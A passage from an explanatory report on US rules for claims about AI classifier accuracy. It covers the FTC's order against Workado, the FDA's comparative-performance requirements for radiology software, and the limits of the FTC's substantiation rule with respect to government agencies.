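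The FTC finalized its order against Workado in August 2025. The order bars the company from advertising the accuracy of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence, and required it to notify customers. The case settled, so no court examined the two figures. The FTC acted only after people had bought the product, whereas a medical regulator can demand evidence before a product is sold.

### Which rules require a comparison with people

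None of these rules generally requires a maker or user to show that AI classifies better than people under the conditions of use. The FDA comes closest, in its regulations for some radiology software that helps doctors detect or diagnose disease. Makers of this software have to show that doctors perform better with it than without it, which tests the doctor and the software together, as most hospitals would use them. But makers can meet the requirement with a laboratory study of stored images, which doesn't reproduce the conditions of use or show whether the software could work without radiologists.

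American law requires companies to have a reasonable basis for objective claims about their products, so a company that advertises a comparison with people needs evidence for it. A seller that says its system beats radiologists in ordinary hospitals would need evidence that covers ordinary hospitals. The FTC can enforce this requirement against businesses but not government agencies, so it can't make NGA substantiate its claim about Maven.
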